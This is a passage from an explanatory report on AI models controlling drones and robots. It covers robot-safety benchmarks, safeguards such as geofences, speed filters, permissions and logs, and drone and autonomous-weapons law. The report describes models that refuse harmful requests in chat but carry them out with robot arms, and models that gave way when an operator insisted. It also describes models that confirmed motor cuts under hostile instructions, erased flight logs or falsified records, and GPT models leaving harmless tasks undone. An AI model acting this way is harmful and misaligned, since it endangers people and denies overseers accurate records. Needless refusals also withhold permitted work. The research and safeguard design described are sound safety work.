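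*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compared what models refuse in chat with what they refuse when they control a two-armed robot. Its benchmark, RoboHarm, has five tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing a baby doll. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they chose gripper positions in simulation. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none when it controlled the real robot.

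The transcripts suggest several reasons. Most often, the model misidentified the object, and sometimes its decision depended on doubt about what the object was. In other trials it named the object correctly but did not work out what would happen. In the 174 trials where a model tried to put the can on the burner, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models brought these up in text. Occasionally a model understood what it was doing and went ahead anyway. Better vision would help with the first two problems but not the last. RoboHarm used only one wording for each task, and an AI model judged the simulated trials.

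*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found large differences in how often models take dangerous actions. In each of the benchmark's eleven tasks, something in the scene makes a harmless instruction dangerous to carry out. For example, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Three open-weight models took the dangerous action in 80% to 90% of episodes when they controlled a simulated arm, although one of them did so in only 2% of episodes in a chat. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting, and two GPT models stayed at or below 10%.

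One of those two was GPT-6 Astra, which had refused nothing in ArmedAgent. It also refused nothing in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), where it controlled a cheap real robot arm and was given instructions such as "put the knife in the toy basket".

| Test | Robot | Trials with a hazard | What GPT-6 Astra did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmedAgent, by Sun and Zhang | Simulated arm | 35 or 36 at each of three levels of reasoning | Refused none; unsafe outcome in 72% to 94% |
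| Early version of RoboHarm, as reported by Grover | Real arms | 100 | Refused 2; carried out 60 |
| Grover's own test | Real arm | 15 | Refused none; completed the harm in 4 |
| SayDo, by Alt | Simulated arm | 100 | Unsafe action in 10% or fewer |

The difference must come from the tasks, the software that connected the model to the robot, or both. In SayDo, the model chose whole actions, such as picking something up or pouring it, and could speak to the operator or stop at any point. In Grover's test, it chose one small movement at a time, and its only way to abandon the task was an option meant for goals it could not achieve.

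Grover also tried asking the model, before the arm moved, whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. This check takes little effort to add. But Grover used pictures recorded at the start of each trial and did not run the test on a working robot, so the check may miss a danger that appears partway through, such as a child running into the garden where a drone is about to land.

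Refusing harmless commands makes a machine less useful. A rescue team would soon stop using a drone that refused a quarter of its searches. In SayDo, the two GPT models left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled the robot, often because they stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. Faults in the simulated robot caused some of these failures.

Some refusals also end when the operator insists. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot, it acted on the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 episodes, but it complied in 54 more after the operator insisted. The GPT models never reversed a refusal. Other researchers have induced models to give robots harmful commands.

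### Good plans that are dangerous

A robot can also do harm that nobody asked for, even when the model has planned the job competently. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested this with 12,279 planning tasks. In each task, the model reads a formal description of a scene, including facts such as a child being near the table, and lists the actions a robot should take. Ordinary software then checks whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any action causes a danger on a list that the model isn't given.

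Across 23 models, the share of plans that were both successful and safe was close to the product of two other numbers:

safe and successful ≈ (share that reach the goal) × (share that avoid danger)

The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced plans that reached the goal in 99.6% of tasks and avoided danger in 71.6%. Multiplying these rates implies that about 71% of its plans were both safe and successful, while about 28% would have worked but were dangerous. The researchers selected these 1,044 tasks because models found them difficult, so dangerous plans are probably less common on ordinary tasks.

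Larger models were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of plans that reached the goal ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. Three closed models did better, avoiding danger in 71% to 81% of plans.

Models were especially poor at recognising dangers such as invasions of privacy and breaches of social norms. One model had a delivery robot interrupt a church service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sensor can detect the change a spill or a burn makes to a scene, but not a lack of consent. This matters for drones because much of the harm they could do in a town is of this kind. However, the study used only written descriptions, and its models, available in November 2025, are older than those in the tests with robot arms.

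### Limited permissions

The simplest safeguard outside the model is to give it only the functions it needs. A model that inspects roofs does not need a command for opening a parcel latch. If the software does not offer that command, the model cannot use it, even if it would otherwise do so.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, a program that sits between a model and a drone. DroneServer treats the model's commands as untrusted and checks each one before passing it on. The model can read the battery level freely, but dangerous functions such as cutting the motors require a second step. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per command, so leaving them out would save little time.

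The second step works like the confirmation box that appears before a computer deletes a file. The server describes the consequences and waits for the model to confirm. This stopped accidental commands and ones with invented authorisation codes. But in simulated tests with hostile instructions, some models read the warning, confirmed, and cut the drone's motors. Only the server's fixed limits on height, speed and area worked every time. Confirmation by the model that gave the command therefore can't replace a person's approval. Ramos Silva and Burke suggest a second step outside the model's control but have not built one.

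Permissions are also a poor defence against a model using a drone to follow someone. A model that can look through the camera and send the drone to a point can follow a person by choosing a new point every few seconds, even if it has no "follow" function. To prevent this, the operator would have to remove the model's access to the camera or its freedom to choose where to fly, and most useful jobs need both.

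### Authorising each action

Permissions set what a model may do in general, and a stricter system also checks each action against the current situation. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to move to a pallet. A model proposes a speed and direction that suit the task, but the information about the aisle is not good enough to show that the movement is safe. A separate check should then reject the command and choose a fallback, without having to examine how the model reached its decision.

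Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, designed a system like this for a simulated excavator. A person first approves a work area, a list of permitted actions, numerical limits and an expiry time. When the model proposes an action, the system calculates the exact movement and issues a single-use permission for it. The system checks everything again just before the machine starts, and then 100 times a second while it moves.

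The second check is necessary because an approval can go out of date. In 552 simulated attempts to get an unauthorised action through, the full system allowed none. A version that did its full checks only at the time of approval allowed 120, including some made after the operator had withdrawn permission. A delivery drone has the same problem if its operator approves a landing in an empty garden and people come out before the drone arrives.

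A check can also be too strict. One version required the excavator to be exactly where it had been when the system approved the movement. It blocked all the unauthorised actions, but it also blocked 24 of 120 legitimate ones because the machine had drifted by 4 millimetres. The full system allowed a small drift and let all 120 through. A drone drifts in the wind even when hovering, so it would need a larger tolerance.

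The excavator system's protection depends on accurate sensors, a correct clock and an honest operator. It can stop a model from dumping soil in the wrong place, but if the operator approves the wrong place, the system will enforce that approval.

### Geofences

A geofence is a software boundary that a vehicle is set not to cross. DroneServer checks each destination against a geofence, and checks whole missions before sending them to the drone. In 110 simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke ordered models to fly a drone 50 kilometres north, far outside the permitted area. No drone left that area. In some trials, however, the model declined to send the command. The result therefore shows that the model's refusals and the geofence worked together, and is weaker evidence about the geofence alone. On real flights inside a netted cage, the server also blocked commands to fly beyond a boundary just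 inside the net.

The flight controller may have its own geofence, but someone can switch it off, and the controller may not report that it is off. DroneServer therefore keeps a separate geofence. An operator who uses both is still protected if one fails, unless both rely on the same faulty position data.

Even a correctly written limit can fail if the software gets the wrong number. Height often causes trouble because software may measure it from sea level, from the take-off point or downwards. While developing DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke found five cases in which mixing these up turned "20 metres above home" into an order to fly underground. They also found that their low-battery protection would never have worked with one flight controller. It was supposed to act when the battery reading fell to 0.25, but that controller reported a quarter-full battery as 25. They fixed this, but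 an operator could easily fly for months without noticing such a fault.

A geofence works best around places where no drone should be, such as an airport or a prison. Homes are harder to protect because a garden may be only 10 metres wide, not much more than the error in an ordinary satellite position, and a camera can see into it from the street. A boundary around a whole town does not stop a drone inside it from hovering outside any window. An owner may also redraw the fence to fly somewhere forbidden, unless the law requires manufacturers to build in one that owners cannot change.

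### Speed, distance and force limits

A safety filter is independent software that checks each movement command and blocks or changes those that break a fixed rule. Suppose a town allows a drone to fly near people only if it obeys this rule:

closing speed ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 5 m)

The closing speed is how fast the gap between the drone and the nearest person is shrinking, in metres per second.

| Distance to the person | Fastest permitted approach |
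|---|---|
| 15 m | 5 m/s |
| 10 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 7 m | 1 m/s |
| 5 m | 0 m/s |
| 4 m | The drone must move away at 0.5 m/s or faster |

If a model commands the drone to fly straight at someone at 4 metres per second from 7 metres away, the filter cuts the speed to 1 metre per second, whatever the reason for the command. A drone that starts 15 metres away and always flies toward the person at the highest speed the filter allows will be 8.7 metres away after two seconds and 5.8 metres away after five. It keeps slowing down and never gets closer than 5 metres.

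Engineers call the mathematics behind this kind of filter a control barrier function. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that use AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include these functions among the ways to keep a machine within safe limits. They point out that filtering a model's text does not check whether the resulting movement is physically safe.

The filter also has to allow for the person's own movement. If someone 7 metres away walks towards the drone at 1.5 metres per second, the gap closes too fast unless the drone backs away at 0.5 metres per second. It may have no room to do that in a narrow street. The drone must also be able to brake in time. Slowing down from 5 metres per second at a distance of 15 metres requires a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. At 55 metres, the rule would permit 25 metres per second, which would require five times the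 deceleration, so the drone also needs an overall speed limit.

An error in measuring the distance to a person changes the gap the drone keeps by the same amount. If the sensor always reports people as 2 metres further away than they are, the drone will stop 3 metres from them instead of 5. If the sensor does not detect a person, the filter cannot keep the drone away from them.

Even with perfect sensors, this filter does not stop a drone from following someone. Suppose a drone stays 20 metres behind a woman as she walks home from work. Its closing speed is zero because the distance between them does not change, and the distance rule would permit up to 7.5 metres per second. The drone can film which door she enters and return the next morning without breaking the rule.

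Increasing the distance does not solve the problem. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, about 157 people live within 100 metres of any point. A drone that had to stay 100 metres from everyone could hardly fly there, and a good camera could still film people from further away. A rule against staying near the same person for more than a minute would come closer to solving it. But to enforce that rule, the drone would have to recognise and track everyone it passed, and the rule is meant to limit that ability.

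Limits on force suit ground robots and arms better than drones. An ISO specification for robots that work beside people gives the force and pressure that different parts of the body can bear, and a slow robot can stop pushing when it reaches those limits. A drone's rotors can cut someone with little force, and the drone may be most dangerous when it is no longer under control. A 1-kilogram drone flying at 5 metres per second has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, but after falling 30 metres it has nearly 300, ignoring air resistance. Software can't reduce that energy once the motors have failed. Keeping drones light and banning flights above crowds would help more than limiting force.

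Slow, gentle movements can also be harmful. The software Grover used limited the arm's speed and range, but in three of five trials the model still put an unlabelled tablet into a bowl of children's snacks.

### Emergency stops

Cutting the power to its motors is usually enough to stop a wheeled robot, but it makes a drone fall. A drone therefore needs several kinds of stop, such as hovering, landing on the spot and flying home, and each can be the wrong choice in some places. Landing on the spot, for example, is sensible over a field but not over a motorway.

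DroneServer carries out commands to land or fly home without confirmation, to avoid delay, but requires confirmation before cutting the motors. At first, a model could still cut the motors without confirmation by using the emergency stop function. Ramos Silva and Burke fixed this after their tests revealed it. If the server loses track of the drone's condition, it still accepts commands to land, hover or return, but rejects commands to take off or go anywhere new. On every real flight, a pilot could also take over by radio.

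Holding a machine still is not always a safe way to stop it. Heydari Shahna and colleagues simulated an excavator swinging a full bucket and closed the work area mid-swing. When the software froze the planned movement, the machine took 6.3 seconds to settle and the motor slightly exceeded its normal limit. When the software planned a smooth stop that accounted for the load, the machine settled in 2.1 seconds and the motor used 74% of its limit. But the smooth stop spilled more soil if the area closed while the bucket was already emptying. Up to 0.33 cubic metres fell into the closed area, compared with 0.24 when the movement froze and 1.23 when nothing intervened. The simulation also paused while the software worked out the smooth stop, whereas a real excavator would keep moving. A drone with a heavy parcel hanging from a cable would presumably need a planned stop too.

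A stop button only helps if someone presses it in time. If a pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and react, a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers another 10 metres. The people below usually have no button. They may see the danger before the pilot does but have no way to alert the pilot.

### Logs

A log that the model cannot change can help someone find out what happened and prevent the next dangerous command, though it does not stop the first. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents falsified parts of their own records. During the hostile tests of DroneServer, some models erased the simulated drone's flight log, but the server kept a separate record of every command, including those it had refused.

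Ramos Silva and Burke also judged each test flight from position data and the server's records, not from the model's own report. This is a good rule for any company that lets a model run its drones, because the model may report that it inspected three roofs when it inspected two, or leave out a detour over a school.

To be useful after an accident, a log has to record more than the route. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* lists other things to record, including the evidence available at the time, the model version, and the reason for each approval or refusal. With these, an investigator can tell whether the model proposed something dangerous, the check failed to block it, or the sensors were wrong. DroneServer's log is not yet digitally signed, so someone with access to the computer could alter it undetected. Storing all of a drone's video would also create a record of everyone it had filmed.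 For most purposes, a company could delete the video sooner than the commands and positions.

The evidence for these barriers comes mostly from the people who built them. DroneServer handled all 29 cases in its safety tests as intended, but its developers wrote those cases themselves and ran them in simulation. They acknowledge that no outside team has attacked the system.

### What a person can approve

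Having a human approve everything an AI-controlled machine does, as people often propose, is impractical when decisions are needed every few seconds. If 20 vehicles each need a decision every 10 seconds, together they need 120 a minute. A person who takes 30 seconds to look at the picture, check the map and decide can make two a minute. Keeping up would take 60 people, or three per vehicle, which is enough staff to fly the drones by hand.

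One person approving all 120 would have half a second for each. They would probably click "yes" every time, and every movement would be recorded as approved by a human, including any that injured somebody. That is worse than having no approval step, because the company could then blame the person who clicked.

A person who makes two decisions a minute can supervise 20 vehicles if each needs a decision only once every 10 minutes. A drone with a 30-minute battery would then get three decisions per flight. The first should cover the purpose, area and time limit together, for example "photograph the roofs on Mill Road until 11 o'clock". The other two can be used for choices that could seriously affect someone, such as whether to follow a person whom the software has matched to a photograph, or whether to lower a parcel into a garden. Fast software, such as the safety filter, has to handle avoiding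 branches and people.

The area and time limits are useful partly because software can enforce them after the person has turned to the next vehicle. If the inspection on Mill Road runs late, the permission expires and the drone flies home. Software cannot enforce the purpose as easily. A drone photographing roofs follows much the same route as one taking pictures through skylights, so someone has to check a sample of the pictures afterwards.

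The approver also needs to understand what they are approving. In SayDo, about three-quarters of the models' reversals came after the operator had only reassured them, without showing any understanding of the danger. Alt suggests that an override should have to name the specific hazard, and that rules should specify who can give one. A pilot might have to confirm "there are people under the landing point" instead of pressing "continue". This would sometimes take longer than 30 seconds, so the pilot would have to supervise fewer vehicles.

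None of this restrains an owner who wants to do harm. A man who uses a drone to follow his former partner will approve the purpose, draw the area around her house and set the time for when she leaves work, so the limits will keep the drone where he wants it. Somebody else must be able to stop him, such as a model developer that can close his account.

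## Which laws apply to AI-controlled drones and robots?

Laws on drones and robots apply whether or not an AI directs the machine, but lawmakers wrote most of them assuming that a person is in control. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of its drones must still follow the rules on registration, remote identification and privacy, and must usually name a person responsible for each flight. None of these laws requires anyone to test how well the agent decides whom to follow.

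### Who may fly, and where

In the United States, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules governs most commercial flights by drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The pilot must hold a certificate, keep the drone in sight and generally below 400 feet (about 120 metres), and fly only one drone at a time. The FAA can waive many of these limits.

Each flight under Part 107 has a certified "remote pilot in command", who is directly responsible for it and answers to the FAA if the drone breaks the rules. Software may do the steering, so an AI agent could choose every turn, but the pilot has to watch and be able to step in and direct the drone.

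Owners must register every drone they fly under Part 107, and hobbyists must register drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Registered drones generally must also broadcast an identifying number and their position, which is called remote identification. Drones with this function built in also broadcast the control station's position. A neighbour with a suitable phone app may be able to receive the broadcast, but only the authorities can match the number to an owner. The broadcast does not include the purpose of the flight or whether an AI is choosing the route.

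Part 108, the proposed rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, would move responsibility from the pilot to the company. Under the version the FAA published in August 2025, the company would appoint a supervisor for its operations as a whole, and coordinators to watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Individual flights would not require a certified pilot. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists remote identification, equipment for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and certification of operators among the main requirements.

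The most disputed part of the proposal concerns who gives way. According to Ray, drones under Part 108 would normally have priority over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to give way to an aircraft that broadcasts its position or is using an airport or heliport. It would also lose priority in the busier kinds of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Many commenters objected that rules that vary by location would cause confusion.

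Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The White House office that reviews regulations has been examining it since 10 July, according to Ryan. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said one reason for the delay was that the department did not want to commit to technology that might soon be out of date. He also said the final rule would be very close to the published proposal. Until the rule takes effect, companies need waivers or exemptions for such flights.

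The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. In the open category, people can fly a drone that weighs less than 25 kilograms without asking permission if they keep it in sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds. Riskier flights fall into the specific category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The certified category is for the riskiest flights, such as carrying passengers, and its rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

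EU law defines a remote pilot as a natural person, so an AI cannot be one. When a drone flies automatically, the pilot must monitor its course and be able to change it at any time. A flight counts as autonomous only if the pilot is unable to intervene. EASA does not allow autonomous flights in the open category. They are possible in the specific category, but the operator must make sure that each of the pilot's tasks is assigned to someone or something.

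Under this definition, autonomy depends on whether a person could intervene, not on who makes the decisions. If an AI agent chooses every movement while a guard watches the screen, ready to press a stop button, the flight is not legally autonomous. The company then needs a competent pilot, but the law treats the agent like an ordinary autopilot.

The EU's open category exempts drones in "follow-me" mode from the line-of-sight rule, but EU law defines that mode as following the remote pilot. If the drone follows anyone else, the pilot must keep it in sight or get an authorisation. This limits how far away someone can be when lawfully using a drone to follow a stranger, but it does not ban following them.

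The United Kingdom kept the EU system when it left and has since changed some details. Since January 2026, people have had to pass a theory test to fly a drone that weighs 100 grams or more, and most new classes of drone have needed remote identification. Most older camera drones do not need it until 2028. British law also defines the remote pilot as an individual who steers the aircraft, or who watches it and can intervene.

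China's interim regulations on drone flights, in force since January 2024, require owners to register under their real names. Pilots need a licence for drones heavier than the "light" class, which ends at 7 kilograms. Small drones can fly in designated low airspace without advance approval, but swarms, flights over crowds, and flights relayed through mobile networks or the internet need approval even there. A group of drones directed by an AI model on a distant server would probably need approval for more than one of these reasons.

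| Rules | Is a human pilot required? | Who mainly answers for the flight? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Part 107 | Yes, one for each drone unless the FAA grants a waiver | The remote pilot in command |
| US, proposed Part 108 | No, but people must supervise | The company |
| EU and UK, open category | Yes | The pilot and the operator |
| EU and UK, specific category | Usually | The operator, and the pilot if there is one |
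| China | Yes, with a licence for heavier drones | The pilot and the organisation that runs the flight |

### Is the machine safe?

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers many ground robots but mostly leaves drones to aviation law. The maker of a robot that moves by itself will have to give a human supervisor a way to stop it remotely. They will also have to protect the robot's control system against tampering and, if its behaviour can change through learning, keep the robot within its set task and area.

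If a machine relies on a machine-learning system whose behaviour can change for a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping before a collision, an outside body must check the machine. An AI agent that only tells a robot where to go next does not perform a safety function, provided that other software prevents collisions. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep the AI model separate from the collision-prevention software, as many engineers would anyway. However, a robot that meets every requirement could still follow the wrong person home, because the regulation mainly covers injury.

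The regulation also covers some changes that customers make. For example, a warehouse may take on the manufacturer's legal duties for a robot if it connects the robot to an AI agent in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and this creates a new danger that requires extra protective equipment.

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose developers must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. When they do, they will mostly not apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component of a drone, because unmanned aircraft are on a list of products that the Act leaves to their own safety laws. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules.

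This exception covers the drone as a product, but not every use of it. Software that recognises faces from a distance is on a separate list of high-risk uses, including when the camera is on a drone. The Act's outright bans, in force since February 2025, also apply to drones.

One of the bans covers real-time face recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
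- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

The earlier search for one missing man among 50,000 people would fit the first exception, though it would produce about 50 false matches. The Act bars police from making a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. Once the high-risk duties apply, two people will generally have to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police from this. A second check would help, but two tired officers looking at the same blurred face may well make the same mistake.

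The ban has wide gaps. It does not cover searches of recorded video after the event, which have looser conditions, or private companies that use face recognition for their own purposes, though data protection law restricts both. It probably also does not cover a drone that tracks a woman by her red coat without identifying her, even if it follows her home.

A new EU directive on product liability may make it easier for someone injured by a drone or robot to get compensation from the company that developed the AI. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this in some difficult cases. The directive covers injuries and property damage, but being filmed is not enough for a claim.

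### Robots on the pavement

The United States has no federal licence for small robots on pavements. Many states have passed delivery-robot laws, which typically limit speed and weight and require the robots to give way to pedestrians. Texas, for example, sets a limit of 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in pedestrian areas, requires insurance, and treats the person who monitors or controls the robot as its operator. The Texas law is written for robots with "remote support and supervision of a human".

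The Texas law applies only to machines built to carry cargo. It does not cover a security robot with no cargo compartment, even one that is the same size as a delivery robot and travels on the same pavement. General laws on negligence and obstruction still apply to the security robot, but the delivery law's speed limits do not.

The EU leaves road and pavement rules largely to its member states. Estonia changed its traffic law in 2017 to allow small delivery robots on pavements, while companies elsewhere often need local permission or an exemption. A robot can therefore carry the safety mark that allows its sale across the EU but still not be permitted on the pavement in a particular town.

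### Armed drones and autonomous weapons

Civilians in the United States may not fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA authorises it. The EU's open category excludes drone flights that carry dangerous goods or drop material, and national weapons laws also apply. Ordinary assault and murder laws cover anyone who uses a drone to attack another person, whether a human or an AI is steering it.

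US policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the defence department revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

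The directive's word "appropriate" is broad enough that a commander who decides when and where to release a weapon might comply without choosing each target. The department can also waive the review in an urgent military situation, and it can rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress. The directive is mainly an internal check against careless designs, and it gives people in a war zone few rights they could enforce.

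International law already requires armed forces using AI-controlled weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Countries disagree about whether they also need a treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. They have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

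GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A group of government experts wrote the draft, then revised it and adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. Under the draft's description, the Ukrainian drones that steer themselves towards a target chosen by a pilot would probably not count. The swarm that the Russian freelancers designed would count, because its software was supposed to choose the targets. Scout AI's Fury is harder to classify, because a commander approved the plan but software later identified the truck.

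The experts agreed on their report after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its elements include a description of these weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do. According to a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting that September (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute and removed important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself what human control should involve.

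The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a decision to negotiate binding rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

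The new mandate allows the experts to recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement because a treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

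As Nakamitsu says, the new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the experts formulated elements of an instrument but did not develop the instrument itself. But two more years of work will not remove the veto held by the countries that opposed binding rules. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. States could avoid the veto by agreeing a treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

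Even a strong protocol would do little to protect towns in peacetime, because the talks concern the law of armed conflict. The UN's human rights office warned before the conference that criminal groups could acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A ban might reduce the supply of such weapons, but police would still have to rely on national criminal law against anyone who used one.

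### Who may stop a drone

In the United States, a drone is legally an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft can be a federal crime. Federal law also forbids private interference with radio signals. Only a few federal departments had clear authority to disable drones until December 2025, when Congress extended it to state and local police who have completed federal training. Police can use this authority only against specified threats, such as those to public gatherings and important facilities. Shops, security firms and homeowners do not have this authority.

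Police in the United Kingdom can order a person to land a drone when they have reasonable grounds to suspect certain offences. This works well when the pilot is nearby, but if an AI agent is directing the drone and the nearest responsible employee is 200 kilometres away, the police first have to find out whom to call.

EU countries make their own rules on when police or the armed forces may act against a drone. Some also let private individuals do so in limited circumstances. In 2019, a local court in Riesa, Germany, acquitted a man who had shot down a drone hovering over his garden, because he was protecting his family's privacy. The ruling came from a low-level court and concerned a drone over a private garden, so it gives nobody a general right to bring down a drone over a street, where it might injure someone as it falls.

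### Six drones over a shopping district

Suppose a group of shops hires a security firm to reduce theft. The firm flies six 1-kilogram camera drones over the district, and an AI agent decides where each one goes and whom it watches. One employee in a control room can order any of the drones to land. The firm does this in Dallas, Texas, and in Cologne, Germany.

In Dallas, the firm's plan is illegal under Part 107 without waivers. The firm would need either six certified pilots, each keeping one drone in sight, or the FAA's permission for one pilot to fly all six from the control room. That pilot could give each drone an average of only 10 seconds of attention per minute. The firm must also register the drones, use remote identification, and get authorisation if the district is in controlled airspace near an airport.

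Flying over shoppers is harder still. Drones heavier than 250 grams must meet limits on the injury they could cause. The lower of the two main limits is the injury from being hit by a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy. A 1-kilogram drone that falls 30 metres has about 20 times that energy. Only part of it would pass into a person the drone hit, but an ordinary drone of this weight would probably not meet the limits without a parachute or similar protection. The firm could use lighter drones, seek a waiver, or keep its drones over the roofs.

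In Cologne, the firm would need an authorisation in the "specific" category, since the employee cannot see the drones and the streets may be crowded. Its risk assessment would have to cover the people below and other aircraft. The firm would also have to register, carry insurance, use remote identification and name a competent pilot. A flight in which the employee could not intervene would count as autonomous, and the firm would have to show the authority who or what performed the pilot's tasks.

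The two cities differ most on filming. Texas restricts drone surveillance of private property and the people on it, but exempts images of public property and the people there, so the firm could lawfully film shoppers in the street. Texas law would generally require the firm to inform shoppers and get their consent before matching their faces to a list of shoplifters.

In Cologne, EU data protection law covers ordinary video as well as face recognition. The firm needs a legal basis for filming, must tell people who is filming them, and must assess the risks in writing before it monitors a public area on a large scale. Matching faces would require an exception such as explicit consent, and walking under a drone does not count as explicit consent. If the firm did the matching on behalf of the police, the AI Act's ban on real-time face recognition would also apply.

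| Issue | Dallas | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| One employee overseeing six drones | Needs FAA waivers | Needs an authorisation that covers it |
| Flying over shoppers | Drones must meet injury limits, or the firm needs a waiver | Part of the risk assessment |
| Filming people in a public street | Largely unrestricted | Data protection duties apply |
| Matching faces for the firm's own use | Notice and consent | Prohibited without an exception such as explicit consent |
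| Proof that the agent picks the right people to follow | No specific duty | No specific duty |

Suppose the agent sees a boy leave a shoe shop in a hurry and wrongly concludes that he has stolen something. It sends a drone, which follows him for 15 minutes until he reaches his front door. The employee is watching another screen. The drone never comes close to anyone and lands safely.

In Dallas, the firm may have broken the conditions of its waiver by leaving the district, and in Cologne the flight may have gone outside the authorised area. Both would be aviation offences regardless of what the drone was following. If the boy had lived inside the district, the Dallas flight might not have broken any aviation rule.

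The law is also unclear about the agent's decision to follow the boy. A stalking charge usually requires a person who meant to follow him or knew about it, and here nobody did. EU data protection law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but lawyers could dispute whether being followed by a drone for 15 minutes is a significant effect. The model's developer would probably owe the boy nothing, because he was not injured.

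In Cologne, the boy could demand a copy of the footage and complain to the data protection authority, but he would first have to notice the drone and find out who was flying it. Remote identification might give him a number, but he could not use it to look up the owner himself.

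## Who could limit AI access to drones and robots?

No single company or authority can control AI access to drones and robots, because different companies often supply the model, the machine and the network, and someone else operates the finished system. Each of them can prevent some harm, but their restrictions also hinder the farmers, rescue teams and inspectors who use the same products. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

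| Who | Misuse by a person | Over-delegation | Unauthorised use by an AI | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Moderate, but fails against open-weight models | Weak | Strong | Mistaken refusals |
| Robot maker | Moderate, but fails against home-built machines | Moderate | Strong | Machines that are harder to adapt |
| Operator | None if the operator is the one misusing the machine | Strong | Moderate | Staff, insurance and paperwork |
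| Cloud or network provider | Weak | Weak | Moderate, if the AI depends on the provider | Less privacy |
| Government | Moderate, mostly through punishment afterwards | Strong, if it checks | Weak directly, but it can make the others act | Fees and delays |

### Model developers

A developer can set usage rules, train its model to refuse, and close accounts. It can also run a misuse classifier, a separate program that checks requests and flags or blocks suspicious ones. After finding that people had misused Claude for weapons work, Anthropic added classifiers that block requests related to weapons development. The company says these classifiers will be imperfect because harmless drones need much of the same engineering, but it would rather use and improve them than have none.

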